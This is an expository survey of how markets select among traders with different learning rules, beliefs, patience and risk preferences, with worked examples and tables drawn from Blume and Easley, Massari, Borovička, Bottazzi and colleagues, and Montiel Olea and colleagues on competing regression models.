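Bottazzi, Giachini and Ottaviani (2023), in *Market selection and learning under model misspecification*, analysed this rule in complete markets with bounded total resources. They assume that the hypotheses treat rounds as independent and give no state a probability near zero. If the truth is some mixture of the hypotheses, they show, a trader can make the long-run loss as small as desired by under-reacting strongly enough. (The explicit bound they print is too small when there are many states, but their argument gives a valid one with a larger constant.)

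This works only if the fraction $u$ is small enough that the neglected manager's blended bet is more accurate than the dominant manager's belief. For the 70% coin, $u$ must be below 0.94. If the coin lands heads 62% of the time, $u$ must be below about 0.2, because a blend with too much of the 80% belief overshoots. In simulations by Bottazzi and colleagues, the threshold calculated this way matched the point at which under-reaction began to help.

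Massari (2025) found in *Under-reaction* that, whatever the sequence of states, an under-reacting trader never loses all his wealth to a Bayesian with the same information. The Bayesian loses everything to him if some combination of the hypotheses is more accurate than any single one and the under-reaction is strong enough. The first result follows from the fund with two managers. Sam's log-wealth never trails that of either hypothesis by more than $\log 2/u$, which is 6.9, so he always has at least 1/1,024 of Ida's wealth if they start equal.

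A trader can also avoid settling on one hypothesis by forgetting earlier tosses. Bottazzi and colleagues consider a trader who returns to the prior before every round and updates only on the latest toss. With Ida's list, this trader forecasts 71.4% after heads and 66.7% after tails. The table gives long-run losses per round for four ways of using the same list.

| Updating rule | Coin lands heads 70% | 60% | 50% |
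|---|---|---|---|
| Bayes' rule (Ida) | 0.0216 | 0 | 0.0204 |
| Under-reaction with $u=0.1$ (Sam) | 0.0012 | 0 | 0.0204 |
| Remembering only the last toss | 0.0011 | 0.0219 | 0.0802 |
| Never updating | 0 | 0.0226 | 0.0872 |

Forgetting works very well for a 70% coin because the average of the two hypotheses happens to be right. For the other coins, it is about as bad as never learning. Sam's long-run loss is never higher than Ida's, but he has no advantage if one hypothesis is correct or the truth lies outside their range.

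In one simulation, Bottazzi and colleagues put four traders in the same market. All of them considered two models, which put the chance of an event at 30% and 80%. When the true chance was 60%, the Bayesian settled on 80% and lost her wealth fastest. The winner averaged the last ten forecasts of an under-reacting trader, which smoothed out their fluctuations. When the true chance was 25%, the Bayesian, the under-reacting trader and the averager all settled on 30% and kept stable shares of the wealth, while the share of the trader who remembered a single state vanished.

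### Tosses that depend on one another

The ranking changes if the hypotheses have the wrong structure. Suppose heads has a 75% chance after heads and a 15% chance after tails, but traders consider only two models, both of which treat tosses as independent, with a 30% or an 80% chance of heads. In the long run, 37.5% of tosses land heads, and the Bayesian settles on the 30% model. She loses 0.199 per round, of which 0.013 comes from having the wrong overall frequency and the rest from ignoring the previous toss.

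The trader who remembers only the last toss loses just 0.107. Its forecast of heads is 66% after heads and 41% after tails, which is inaccurate but moves in the right direction. In the simulation by Bottazzi and colleagues, this trader held nearly all the wealth in under 100 rounds. When they used a coin that tends to alternate, with a 15% chance of heads after heads and 75% after tails, the averager won in about 200 rounds. A trader who under-reacts is still protected from losing everything to a Bayesian, but can lose to traders using other rules, because averaging past forecasts makes it harder to follow real changes in the chance of heads.

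Psychologically motivated rules can also beat Bayesians. In a 1998 model of investor sentiment by Barberis, Shleifer and Vishny, an investor believes that company earnings alternate between phases in which changes tend to reverse and phases in which they tend to continue, although earnings actually follow a random walk. Antico, Bottazzi and Giachini (2023) had such an investor compete against a misspecified Bayesian and report that either trader can vanish, depending on the parameters.

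For example, suppose Vic believes that a coin switches from time to time between phases in which each toss has a 40% chance of repeating the previous one and phases in which that chance is 60%. He is therefore never sure which phase the coin is in, and his forecast for heads stays strictly between 40% and 60%. If the coin is fair, he loses less per round than Ida does once she has settled on 60%, so she vanishes. If the coin lands heads 60% of the time, Ida has a correct hypothesis and Vic vanishes.

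### Prices more accurate than every trader's model

Suppose a coin lands heads 70% of the time. Ben believes the chance of heads is 60%, Zoe believes it is 80%, and each bets according to their own belief alone. Ben eventually ends up with all the wealth, and the price of the heads security settles at 0.60. Selection favours Ben, the better trader, but it also removes Zoe, whose overestimate had offset his underestimate.

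Dindo and Massari (2020), in an article on the wisdom of the crowd, study traders who learn naively from prices by mixing the market's forecast with their own. Bottazzi and colleagues note that prices and wealth shares in that economy follow the same equations as under-reaction. Sam's two managers can therefore be treated as real traders. If Ben and Zoe each give 90% weight to the price and 10% to their own belief, both survive, and the price stays close to 0.70. The price's average loss is 0.0012 per round, the same as Sam's, while Ben's own model loses 0.0216.

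In betting terms, each of them stakes only a tenth of what the Kelly rule prescribes for their belief. This keeps the less accurate trader in the market, and the price can be accurate only if both remain. If the coin landed heads 50% of the time, Ben and Zoe would both overestimate the chance of heads, so no average of their beliefs could be right. Zoe would vanish from the market, and the price would settle at 0.60 no matter how much weight the two traders gave the market price in their bets.

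### Exact ties

Two traders who believe that a fair coin has a 40% and a 60% chance of landing heads are equally wrong, so the log of their wealth ratio is a random walk and neither drives the other out. The market price never settles, although it spends most of its time near one of the two beliefs. The chance that one trader holds more than 99% of the wealth is 73% after 1,000 tosses and 91% after 10,000. When one trader holds that much, the price is very near 0.40 or 0.60, and an observer could easily conclude that this trader has won for good. The other trader will eventually take the lead with probability one, but the average wait is infinite.

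For most lists of hypotheses, a tie occurs only if the truth has a particular value. Ida's two hypotheses, 60% and 80%, tie if the coin lands heads about 70.67% of the time, and her posterior then swings between them forever. She ends up certain of 60% if the true chance is 70%, and certain of 80% if it is 71%. Exact ties may be rare in practice, but nearly tied traders behave much like tied ones for thousands of rounds.

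Ties can also favour a trader who has no model of the coin. With logarithmic utility, a trader who adopts the market price as her belief makes no net bets, so her share of wealth stays constant. Massari shows that if everyone is more averse to risk than logarithmic utility implies, and the lead among the other traders keeps changing, she ends up with all the wealth. The others expect to profit from one another's mistakes, so they feel richer, save less and push up interest rates. She expects no such profit and gains by saving at those rates. If everyone is less averse to risk than with logarithmic utility, the effect reverses and her share falls towards zero.

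### Price probabilities

Market prices behave like a Bayesian's forecasts if traders have logarithmic utility. Massari (2020), in *Price Probabilities*, asked what forecasts prices would imply if traders had other attitudes to risk, and whether a forecaster could use those instead of Bayes' rule. He gives an explicit formula for traders who all have the utility function $(c^{1-\gamma}-1)/(1-\gamma)$, where $c$ is consumption and a higher $\gamma$ means more aversion to risk. After rescaling so that the probabilities sum to one, the forecast for state $s$ is proportional to

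$$\Big(\sum_i c_i\,p_i(s)^{1/\gamma}\Big)^{\gamma},\qquad\text{where } c_i \text{ is proportional to } c_i(0)\,P_i(s_1,\dots,s_T)^{1/\gamma}.$$

Here $c_i$ is trader $i$'s share of consumption and $P_i$ is the probability she gave to the states so far. A forecaster can apply the formula without any market by treating each hypothesis on a list as an imaginary trader. The limit $\gamma=1$ gives Bayes' rule. With $\gamma=2$, the weights change as if each past toss counted as half a toss.

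Massari proves that all these rules do about as well as Bayes' rule if the true model is in the prior. If $\gamma$ is above one, the rule's log-wealth is never more than a constant below a Bayesian's, and on some sequences it exceeds the Bayesian's by an amount that grows without limit. If $\gamma$ is below one, the rule's log-wealth can fall below the Bayesian's without limit and never exceeds it by more than a constant.

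In one of his examples, the two hypotheses are that the probability of heads is 1/3 or 2/3, and the tosses alternate, starting with heads. Before every even toss there has been one more head than tails, so a Bayesian gives tails a probability of only 4/9. The rule with $\gamma=2$ reacts less to the extra head and gives tails 8/17. Both give heads 1/2 before every odd toss, so each pair of tosses multiplies the wealth of someone who bets on the rule's forecasts, relative to the Bayesian's, by 18/17. After 100 tosses, that bettor is 17 times as rich as the Bayesian.

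The advantage grows without limit only if the Bayesian's posterior never settles, as in a tie. On Ida's 70% coin, the rule with $\gamma=2$ also settles on 60%, because counting every toss as half a toss makes the weights change more slowly but doesn't change which hypothesis gains weight. Sam does better there because his rule lets a hypothesis with little weight recover.

### The case for Bayes' rule

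The bound that protected Cleo applies to every hypothesis on a Bayesian's list, true or false, so Ida never trails either of hers by more than 0.69. Sam's bound is ten times larger, at 6.9. If he under-reacted more strongly, with $u=0.01$, his long-run loss on the 70% coin would fall to about 0.0001 per round, but he could trail the better hypothesis by as much as 69. Strong under-reaction is therefore risky for a trader who may have a correct hypothesis and a limited number of rounds to use it.

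Ida could also fix her problem within Bayes' rule by treating every mixture of her two hypotheses as a hypothesis of its own, which would give her an evenly spread prior over biases from 60% to 80%. On the 70% coin she would lose about 1.2 in total over the first 1,000 tosses, roughly as much as Sam. After 10,000 tosses she would have lost about 2.4 and Sam about 12. He would eventually vanish, as he would against a no-regret learner like Nora.

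Massari objects that this changes the learner's starting information, when the question is how best to use a given list of hypotheses. He adds that larger sets of hypotheses take longer to learn, and that Ida has little reason to keep to her prior once something happens that it ruled out, such as the share of heads tending to 70%. He would judge rules by their accuracy instead. But Sam's rule also depends on assumptions, because his forecasts, like anyone's, match those of a Bayesian with some prior over whole sequences. They do well when the truth lies between the hypotheses. A trader who suspects that it does can build that into her prior, and will then learn the right mixture instead of fluctuating around it.

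Bottazzi and colleagues found no general ranking of the rules they compared, but they identified one rule whose users survive whatever the true model is, if all traders are equally patient. A trader following it applies Bayes' rule with the other traders' forecasts as the hypotheses. If she gave equal prior weight to Ida and Sam, and all three started with equal wealth, she would never trail the richer of them by more than 0.69 in log-wealth. To use the rule in a real market, she would have to know how every other trader forecasts.

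## Markets in which the learner with the better model loses

In the contests so far, everyone saved the same fraction of their wealth, so traders differed only in how well they bet. But wealth also depends on how much a trader spends. A trader who saves more than her competitors can bet worse than they do and still end up richer. A trader who knows the true probabilities can therefore lose everything to traders who don't know them but save more.

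### Patience against accuracy

A trader's discount factor, $\beta$, measures her patience. If $\beta$ is 0.95, she values utility one round from now at 95% of utility today. If she also has logarithmic utility, she saves 95% of her wealth each round and spends the rest, whatever the prices are.

Suppose that Ana knows the coin lands heads 70% of the time and has a discount factor of 0.95, while Ben believes it lands heads 60% of the time and has a discount factor of 0.98. The price cancels from their wealth ratio as before, but each round now also multiplies Ben's wealth relative to Ana's by 0.98/0.95. This adds 0.0311 to the log of the ratio, while betting on his wrong belief subtracts only 0.0216 on average. After 1,000 rounds he is typically about 13,000 times as rich as she is, although there is a 7% chance that she is ahead. The price of the heads security settles at 0.60 instead of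 the correct 0.70.

Blume and Easley combine the two effects in a survival index,

$$s_i=\log\beta_i-I_q(p_i),$$

the log of the discount factor minus the relative entropy. Ana's index is −0.0513 and Ben's is −0.0418. In complete markets whose total resources stay within fixed bounds, every trader whose index is below the highest one vanishes.

Blume and Easley (2006), in *The Market Organism*, give a short proof that doesn't require logarithmic utility. In complete markets, trade continues until the traders' marginal utilities (the value to each of a little more consumption) satisfy

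$$\frac{u_A'(c_A)}{u_B'(c_B)}=\kappa\left(\frac{\beta_B}{\beta_A}\right)^{T}\frac{P_B(s_1,\dots,s_T)}{P_A(s_1,\dots,s_T)},$$

where $\kappa$ is a constant that depends on starting wealth. By the law of large numbers, the log of the right side grows at a rate of $s_B-s_A$ per round. This is positive here, so the ratio grows without limit. Ben can't consume more than the economy's total resources, so his marginal utility can't fall to zero. Ana's must therefore rise without limit, which means that her consumption tends to zero.

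Even a slight advantage in patience eventually outweighs the $\frac d2\log T$ penalty for estimating $d$ parameters. If Una, who has to learn the coin's bias, had a discount factor of 0.951 and Ana's were 0.95, Una would overtake Ana after about 3,800 rounds and eventually take the whole market. Ana wouldn't regret this, because she prefers to consume early.

Even a trader with the highest index can vanish if others tie with her. Suppose there are four equally likely states and Ana knows this. She has four rivals, each of whom gives a different state a probability of 40% and the other three 20% each. Each rival's discount factor is 5.1% higher than Ana's, just enough to make all five indices equal. If they start with equal wealth, a rival whose favourite state has occurred $n$ times in $T$ rounds has $2^{\,n-T/4}$ times Ana's wealth. Ana keeps up with all four only while the states have occurred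 almost equally often. But the four counts form a random walk in three dimensions, which eventually stops returning to its starting point, so Ana vanishes. After 10,000 rounds, the richest rival typically has about $2^{50}$ times her wealth. Blume and Easley prove the general result, which needs at least four states. With fewer, the random walk keeps returning, and Ana survives.

### An optimist nobody can bet against

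In a market without separate bets on every state, a false belief can make a trader save more. In Blume and Easley's example, the only asset doubles in value every round. Ana knows this. Otto is certain that it triples, and never changes his mind. Both live off their investments, get utility $\sqrt c$ from consuming $c$, and have a discount factor of $1/\sqrt8$, or about 0.35.

A trader who expects a return of $R$ will save until she gains nothing by moving a little more consumption from this round to the next. That requires

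$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{c_t}}=\frac{\beta R}{\sqrt{c_{t+1}}},\qquad\text{so}\qquad \frac{c_{t+1}}{c_t}=\beta^2R^2=\frac{R^2}{8}.$$

If she saves a fraction $a$ of her wealth each round, she expects her wealth and consumption to grow by a factor of $aR$. Setting this equal to $R^2/8$ gives $a=R/8$. So Ana saves a quarter of her wealth and Otto saves three eighths.

Both actually earn a return of 2, so Ana's wealth halves each round while Otto's falls by a quarter. If they start with equal wealth, Ana has 40% of their combined wealth after one round, 1.7% after ten and 0.03% after twenty.

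Ana can't profit from what she knows because she and Otto can only buy the same asset. If someone added a security that paid only when the asset tripled, she could sell it to Otto and never have to pay. In a version in Blume and Easley's 2006 article, the traders are less certain, and adding the security drives the optimist out of the market.

Survival also depends on the shape of the utility function. With logarithmic utility, Ana and Otto would save the same fraction whatever return they expected, and their relative wealth would never change. A correct trader with logarithmic utility also chooses the portfolio with the highest expected log return from the available assets. Even if markets are incomplete, nobody who lives off investments and saves the same fraction of wealth can outgrow her in the long run. If utility is more curved than the logarithm, people who expect high returns save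 less because they feel richer, so a pessimist would drive Ana out.

*Belief Heterogeneity and Survival in Incomplete Markets* (Coury and Sciubba, 2009) shows that the problem extends beyond one example. If some bets are repeatedly unavailable, then under mild conditions any survivor's choices are consistent with beliefs that never merge with the truth. Suppose a share pays 2, 1 or 0 with equal probability, and the only other asset is a bond that always pays 1. A trader whose consumption is the same in all three cases thinks the probabilities are 45%, 10% and 45%. She is badly wrong about the middle outcome, but she correctly expects the share to pay 1 on average. She therefore values both assets correctly, and nobody can sell her a bet on the middle outcome.

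That mistake does not affect her behaviour, but Coury and Sciubba also construct survivors whose mistakes affect prices. Suppose two traders with logarithmic utility can trade only a bond. Each round, both receive an income of 1 or both receive 2, with equal probability. One trader has correct beliefs and a discount factor of 0.95, and the other has a discount factor of 0.93. If the impatient trader also had correct beliefs, she would want to borrow, which would raise the interest rate. But if she believes that the chance of a low income is 53.2%, her fear of bad times exactly offsets her impatience, and neither wants to trade. Both consume their incomes forever, so she survives although she is both less patient and less accurate.

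She survives because she can't sell her future income in advance. In complete markets she would gradually sell it until she had almost nothing left. But incomplete markets don't always protect traders. Coury and Sciubba compare their result with work by Beker and Chattopadhyay on two traders who use one asset to insure against uncertain incomes. Under their conditions, either one trader vanishes or both repeatedly come arbitrarily close to consuming nothing. This can happen even if both traders have the same correct beliefs and the same patience.

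### Economies that grow or shrink

The proof for complete markets relied on a limit to total resources. If the economy grows forever, Ben's marginal utility can fall to zero, and the shape of utility starts to matter. Suppose that total resources grow at a rate of $g$ per round, and that trader $i$'s marginal utility is $c^{-\gamma_i}$, where $\gamma_i$ is her aversion to risk, as before, and equals 1 for logarithmic utility. Write each trader's consumption as a share of the growing total and substitute it into the condition on marginal utilities. The highest value of

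$$\log\beta_i-I_q(p_i)-\gamma_i\,g$$

then decides who survives. Blume and Easley derive an equivalent index in their survey.

Suppose the economy grows by 2% a round and Ana and Ben are equally patient, but Ana's $\gamma$ is 3 and Ben's is 1. Without the discount factor, Ana's index is −0.060 and Ben's is −0.0416, so Ben takes over despite his false belief. If the economy shrank by 2% a round, Ana would win even faster than in an economy of constant size.

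In a growing economy, everyone expects to be richer later. The higher a trader's $\gamma$, the less she values extra consumption when she will already be rich, and the less she saves. Blume and Easley point out that this would happen even in an economy without risk, so the result depends on how willing traders are to let their consumption vary over time, and it is misleading to explain it by their attitudes to risk.

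Yan's *Natural Selection in Financial Markets* (2008) studies investors who disagree about the economy's average growth rate. Survival again depends on an index that combines accuracy, patience and risk aversion, though here the investor with the lowest value survives. If all investors have the same preferences, those with incorrect beliefs can't survive in the long run.

### Separating risk from saving

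In these models, $\gamma$ measures both a trader's aversion to risk and her aversion to consumption that varies over time. Economists who study asset prices often use Epstein–Zin preferences, in which $\gamma$ measures only aversion to risk and a second parameter, $\rho$, measures aversion to varying consumption. If $\rho$ is below 1, a trader who expects higher returns saves more. These preferences are not time-separable, meaning that a trader's utility is not a sum of separate terms for each period.

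Borovička (2020) shows in *Survival and Long-Run Dynamics with Heterogeneous Beliefs under Recursive Preferences* that, under recursive preferences, a trader with wrong beliefs can survive alongside one with correct beliefs or even end up with nearly all the wealth, although markets are complete and both traders have the same preferences. The traders disagree about the economy's average growth rate and never revise their beliefs.

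To find out who survives, consider a time when one trader has almost nothing. The other trader then sets the prices. If the poor trader's wealth grows faster than the rich one's, she recovers, and if that is true whichever of them is poor, both survive. Suppose the economy's growth has volatility $\sigma$, and an optimist overestimates average growth by $\omega\sigma$. QuantEcon's *Survival and Long-Run Dynamics under Recursive Preferences*, an online lecture on Borovička's article, derives how much faster her log-wealth grows than a correct trader's when she has almost nothing:

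$$\omega\sigma\;-\;\frac{\omega}{\gamma}\left(\sigma+\frac{\omega}{2\gamma}\right)\;+\;\frac{1-\rho}{\rho}\left(\omega\sigma+\frac{\omega^2}{2\gamma}\right).$$

The optimist borrows to buy more of the risky asset. The first term is the extra return she earns for bearing that risk, and the second is the log-wealth she loses to fluctuations in her portfolio. The third comes from saving. She expects high returns, so she saves more than the correct trader if $\rho$ is below 1 and less if it is above 1. With ordinary preferences, $\gamma=\rho$, and the three terms add up to $-\omega^2/(2\gamma)$, which is always negative, so the optimist vanishes.

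Suppose volatility is 2% a year, the optimist overestimates growth by half a percentage point, and $\rho$ is 0.67. If $\gamma$ is 5, she invests 3.5 times her wealth in the risky asset. The three terms are about +0.50%, −0.23% and +0.55% a year, so she recovers whenever she becomes poor. Borovička (2013), an earlier draft of the article, describes such a trader as able to "outsave" her extinction. If $\gamma$ is 1, she takes a much larger risk and the terms are +0.5%, −3.6% and +1.8%, so she keeps getting poorer. QuantEcon works out the outcome for every value of $\gamma$ in this example.

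| Risk aversion $\gamma$ | Long-run outcome |
|---|---|
| below 0.39 | one trader takes everything, and luck decides which |
| 0.39 to 1.47 | the correct trader takes everything |
| 1.47 to 10.7 | both survive |
| above 10.7 | the optimist takes everything |

When risk aversion is high, neither trader bets much on their disagreement, but the optimist still holds somewhat more of the risky asset, which pays a large premium. QuantEcon also shows that both traders can survive only if $\gamma$ is greater than $\rho$. Pessimists can survive too, but for a much narrower range of preferences.

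### A crowd that is right on average

Massari's 2019 article describes a market where the winners don't learn. Traders bet on the colour of a ball drawn from a Pólya urn, which starts with one red ball and one white ball. In each round, someone draws a ball at random and returns it with another of the same colour. Informed traders, who see the contents of the urn before every draw, compete with a crowd that contains one trader for every fixed chance of red between 0 and 1. Each member of the crowd is certain of his number and never changes it. They are all wrong, because the contents of the urn keep changing.

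After $k$ reds in $T$ draws, the urn contains $k+1$ red balls out of $T+2$. The true chance of red is therefore $(k+1)/(T+2)$, which is the same as Una's forecast. So the true probability of a whole sequence is also the probability that Una would give it,

$$P_*(s_1,\dots,s_T)=\int_0^1\theta^k(1-\theta)^{T-k}\,d\theta .$$

The integral is also the average probability that the crowd's members gave to the sequence, so their combined belief is exactly correct, although every member is wrong. With logarithmic utility, each trader's wealth is proportional to the probability he gave to the sequence, so the crowd and the informed traders would keep their starting shares forever.

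Now suppose that everyone values consumption at $\sqrt c$, so that $\gamma=\frac12$. Each trader's consumption is then proportional to the square of the probability he gave to the sequence. (In general, the power is $1/\gamma$.) If the two groups start equal,

$$\frac{\text{crowd's consumption}}{\text{informed traders' consumption}}=\frac{\text{average of }p_i^2}{(\text{average of }p_i)^2},$$

where $p_i$ is the probability that member $i$ of the crowd gave to the sequence. The average of a set of squares is greater than the square of the average unless all the numbers are equal. As the draws continue, the $p_i$ become more and more unequal, so the ratio grows. If half the balls drawn are red, the crowd consumes 5.7 times as much as the informed traders after 100 draws and 56 times as much after 10,000. The informed traders vanish. If $\gamma$ were above 1, the inequality would reverse and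 the crowd would vanish instead.

The crowd wins by saving more. Each member thinks that claims on the sequences he expects are cheap. With $\gamma$ below 1, he saves more when he expects a high return, and the members' combined saving lowers interest rates. The informed traders see that the prices of red and white are about right, so they have little to bet on, and they respond to the low interest rates by spending. Massari shows that the crowd's total consumption behaves like that of a single trader with correct beliefs and extra patience.

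Within the crowd, nearly all the wealth goes to the traders whose number is closest to the share of red balls drawn. Massari calls them lucky. A trader has skill if, with probability one, the probability he gives the sequence divided by its true probability stays above zero in the long run. He is lucky if he has no skill but this ratio stays above zero for the sequence that occurs. In a Pólya urn, the share of red settles at a limit that is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. Each member of the crowd has zero probability of matching that limit exactly, but someone always does. If half of 10,000 draws are red, the trader who believed in 50% gave the sequence 80 times the probability that the informed traders did.

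Prices still become correct, because they come to reflect the lucky trader's belief, which equals the limiting share of red, and the contents of the urn approach the same limit. If 70 of the first 100 draws are red and the crowd alone sets prices, then with $\gamma=\frac12$ the price implies a 69.7% chance of red on the next draw, and the true chance is 69.6%. Massari also cites models with the opposite failure, by Kogan and colleagues among others, in which mistaken traders vanish but continue to distort prices.

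The crowd wins only if its members' beliefs vary widely, $\gamma$ is low enough, and chance determines the long-run share of red. Under the third condition, even the informed traders can't know where the share will settle, so their total regret grows like $\frac12\log T$. The crowd's loss, in comparable terms, grows like $\frac\gamma2\log T$. If the draws instead came from a coin with a fixed 70% bias, Ana's expected regret would stay bounded and the crowd would vanish. If each member of the crowd had separate fixed numbers for draws after a red and draws after a white, the crowd's loss would double, and it would beat the informed traders only if $\gamma$ were below $\frac12$.

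Blume and Easley refute a 1991 suggestion by De Long, Shleifer, Summers and Waldmann that mistaken traders could survive as a group because a few of them would become rich enough to make up for the rest. They use a market in which each trader bets on a separate coin. Suppose each coin lands heads 60% of the time and correct bets double the money staked. Informed traders put 60% of their wealth on heads and the rest on tails, while mistaken traders put 80% on heads and the rest on tails. The mistaken traders' expected wealth grows by 12% a round and the informed traders' by 4%. But in a typical run, each mistaken trader loses about 8% a round and each informed trader gains about 2%. The mistaken group's share of wealth therefore tends to zero for any finite number of traders, although expected growth would determine each group's total wealth if there were infinitely many.

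Massari's informed traders also vanish completely only if the crowd is infinite, but his result holds approximately for a large finite crowd. Suppose the crowd has 100 members with different fixed beliefs, and the coin's true bias is drawn at random from those beliefs. The informed traders know how the bias is drawn but not which one was drawn. If $\gamma$ is $\frac12$ and the groups start equal, the informed traders survive but end up with only 1/101 of the total consumption, and nearly all the rest goes to the crowd member whose belief matches the true bias.

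### How common these conditions are

Massari's crowd example requires the most unusual combination of circumstances, and prices still end up right. Economic growth is common, but with ordinary preferences it helps mistaken traders only if traders differ in how they value consumption. According to Borovička's draft, Kogan and colleagues showed that if all traders have the same time-separable preferences, with bounded relative risk aversion, the most accurate traders win however the economy grows.

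It is harder to say how common Borovička's exceptions are. He argues that they arise under preferences that many asset-pricing researchers consider realistic, but these researchers often choose such preferences because they help models reproduce market prices, which is only indirect evidence about how people save. His traders also never learn, which is somewhat plausible because the optimist's error is hard to detect. With volatility of 2% a year, it would take 16 years of data for the standard error to fall to half a percentage point, the size of the optimist's error.

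Differences in patience are also common, but their effect depends on how often people bet. More frequent betting increases the yearly advantage of accuracy but not that of patience. Suppose each round in the example of Ana and Ben lasts a year. If they bet on two independent tosses a year instead of one, Ben's patience still gains him 0.0311 a year, but his bad bets now lose him 0.0432, and Ana wins. Patience is therefore most likely to outweigh accuracy when people disagree about rare events, such as recessions.

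Selection can be slow even when all the conditions for it hold. QuantEcon simulates a complete market with ordinary preferences, in which one trader has correct beliefs and the other overestimates growth by 0.2 percentage points a year. The mistaken trader still has a 24% chance of being ahead after 200 years.

Missing markets are probably the most common of these conditions. Few people can sell their future wages, and exchanges list no securities for most of the events people disagree about. Blume and Easley acknowledge that there is no general account of which incomplete market structures let mistaken traders survive.

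Completing the market may not be desirable. Blume, Cogley and colleagues (2015), in *A Case for Incomplete Markets*, argue that people who disagree can willingly make bets that leave them worse off, judged by the true probabilities. In one of their examples, two traders with logarithmic utility share one unit of consumption. One thinks the first of two states has a 60% chance, and the other thinks 40%. In a complete market, each ends up with 0.6 units in the state they think more likely and 0.4 in the other. If the first state's true chance is between about 45% and 55%, both would have higher expected utility from sharing the unit equally.

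## Regression models of different sizes, compared by their own confidence

When a firm auctions an advertising slot, the bidder who expects to earn the most from it wins, regardless of how accurate her past forecasts were. *Competing Models* (Montiel Olea, Ortoleva and colleagues, 2019) studies which Bayesians win this kind of contest. With little data, someone who leaves out most of the variables that matter can beat someone who includes them all. With plenty of data, someone who includes useless variables can still win, although in a betting market the extra parameters would eventually make her lose all her wealth.

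### Bidding on one's own accuracy

The bidders want to predict a quantity $y$, such as how much a customer will spend, from variables $x_1,\dots,x_k$, such as age and location. They agree that

$$y=\beta_1x_1+\dots+\beta_kx_k+\varepsilon,$$

where $\varepsilon$ is normally distributed noise with an unknown variance $\sigma^2$. They disagree about which variables matter. Each bidder has a list of variables, is certain that every variable off her list has a coefficient of zero, and has to estimate the rest. All of them see the same $n$ observations. The winner then sees the variables for a new case, makes a forecast $f$, and receives $M-(y-f)^2$, where $M$ is a large fixed sum.

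In a second-price auction, the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid, so each bidder does best to bid exactly what she thinks the asset is worth. Each therefore bids $M$ minus the squared error she expects to make, and the one who expects the smallest error wins. Because they all have the same data, a rival's bid gives nobody a reason to revise her estimate. Montiel Olea and colleagues suggest that company boards and elections may work similarly, if people who show more confidence gain more influence.

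A bidder's best forecast uses her average estimate of each coefficient. Her error is then the noise plus whatever comes from having the coefficients wrong. If the variables are uncorrelated and each has a variance of one, the squared error she expects is

$$L=\mathbb{E}[\sigma^2\mid\text{data}]+\sum_{i\text{ on her list}}\mathrm{Var}(\beta_i\mid\text{data}).$$

The first term measures how well her list fits the data, because she has to treat everything it can't explain as noise. The second is her uncertainty about the coefficients. After many observations, each coefficient has a variance of about $\sigma^2/n$, so a list of $d$ variables adds about $d\sigma^2/n$. A longer list therefore adds more uncertainty, even though no bidder deliberately penalises length.

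### Why short lists win at first

To study small samples, Montiel Olea and colleagues give the bidders standard priors, normal for the coefficients and inverse gamma for the noise variance. They scale these priors so that every bidder expects the same error before seeing any data. Otherwise a bidder could win just by starting out more confident.

With one observation and uncorrelated variables, the winner always has exactly one variable on her list, no matter how many affect $y$. A single observation reveals more about a coefficient when its variable takes an extreme value, and a longer list dilutes that information. The winner is therefore the bidder whose only variable is furthest from zero, whatever the value of $y$. Simulations suggest that after $n$ observations the winner has at most $n$ variables, but Montiel Olea and colleagues could not prove it. For their other small-sample results,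 they let the data grow while making the priors more dogmatic, so that chance variation averages out but the priors still matter.

They illustrate the trade-off with two forecasters, here called Lena and Max. Lena considers one variable, and Max considers a hundred, all of which matter. The noise has a variance of 1, and the hundred coefficients are independent draws with a variance of 0.01 each, so together the variables account for as much of the variation in $y$ as the noise does. Max's prior for the coefficients is exactly right. Lena's prior gives her one coefficient the same total variance. Both start with an estimate of 1 for the noise variance and give it the weight of two observations. The table shows average squared errors.

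| Observations | Error Lena expects | Error Lena actually makes | Error Max expects and makes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| 5 | 1.82 | 2.30 | 1.98 |
| 20 | 1.91 | 2.09 | 1.91 |
| 100 | 1.97 | 2.01 | 1.62 |
| 1,000 | 1.99 | 1.99 | 1.10 |

Five observations cut Lena's uncertainty about her coefficient from 1 to about 0.3, while Max's total uncertainty barely changes. Lena has begun to notice that her list fits badly, but she has raised her estimate of the noise only to about 1.5, when the variation she can't explain is about 2. So she outbids Max, although her forecasts are worse than his and worse than they were before she saw any data. If the bids take these average values, she pays $M-1.98$ for an asset that is worth $M-2.30$ in her hands.

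Lena and Max are level after about 20 observations. Max still has five times as many coefficients as observations, so he hasn't learned much about them. They are level because Lena now realises how much she can't explain.

Montiel Olea and colleagues point out that this makes simple models hard to interpret. A successful investor who uses only a few variables may have chosen them carefully to avoid overfitting, or she may be a Bayesian who never considered any others and won because she was overconfident.

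### Why useless variables survive

With enough data, every bidder's uncertainty about the coefficients disappears and only the fit matters. A bidder whose list omits a relevant variable always counts its effect as noise, so her chance of beating someone with exactly the right list tends to zero. This holds for a wide range of priors, and even if the noise isn't normal.

Now suppose a bidder has all the relevant variables and $k$ useless ones. The useless variables will fit some of the noise by chance, which lowers her estimate of its variance by about $\sigma^2\chi^2_k/n$, where $\chi^2_k$ is again the sum of $k$ squared standard normal variables. Her uncertainty about the extra coefficients adds about $k\sigma^2/n$. If both bidders have the standard priors with the same settings and very vague beliefs about the coefficients, the longer list wins whenever

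$$\chi^2_k>k .$$

The number of observations cancels out, so the longer list's chance of winning does not depend on the size of the dataset. That chance is about 32% with one useless variable, 37% with two and 44% with ten, and it never reaches 50%.

Montiel Olea and colleagues simulated an auction with six variables, five of them relevant, and 63 bidders, one for every possible list of variables. They drew 5,000 datasets at each size from 1 to 50 observations. Bidders with short lists usually won on the smallest datasets. The bidder with the correct list won more often as the datasets grew, but the bidder with all six variables also kept winning, at a rate that appeared to level off.

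The bidder with a useless variable wins when chance has pushed the variable's estimated coefficient far from zero, which also makes her forecasts worse. When the variables are uncorrelated, useless ones worsen forecasts of new data by the same amount that they improve the fit to past data. In the auctions she wins, the variable adds about 2.5 times as much error as it does on average.

The initial guess about the noise also keeps its influence. It affects a bidder's expected error by an amount proportional to $1/n$, which is negligible in itself but as large as the other differences between the two bidders. Suppose the noise variance is really 1, and each bidder gives her initial guess the weight of two observations. If the bidder with the right list first guesses 2 and the one with a useless extra variable guesses 1, the longer list wins with a probability that tends to one. (The 2019 version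 has this effect the wrong way round. It credits the longer list's success to a high initial guess by its own holder, but a high guess makes her expect larger errors and bid less.)

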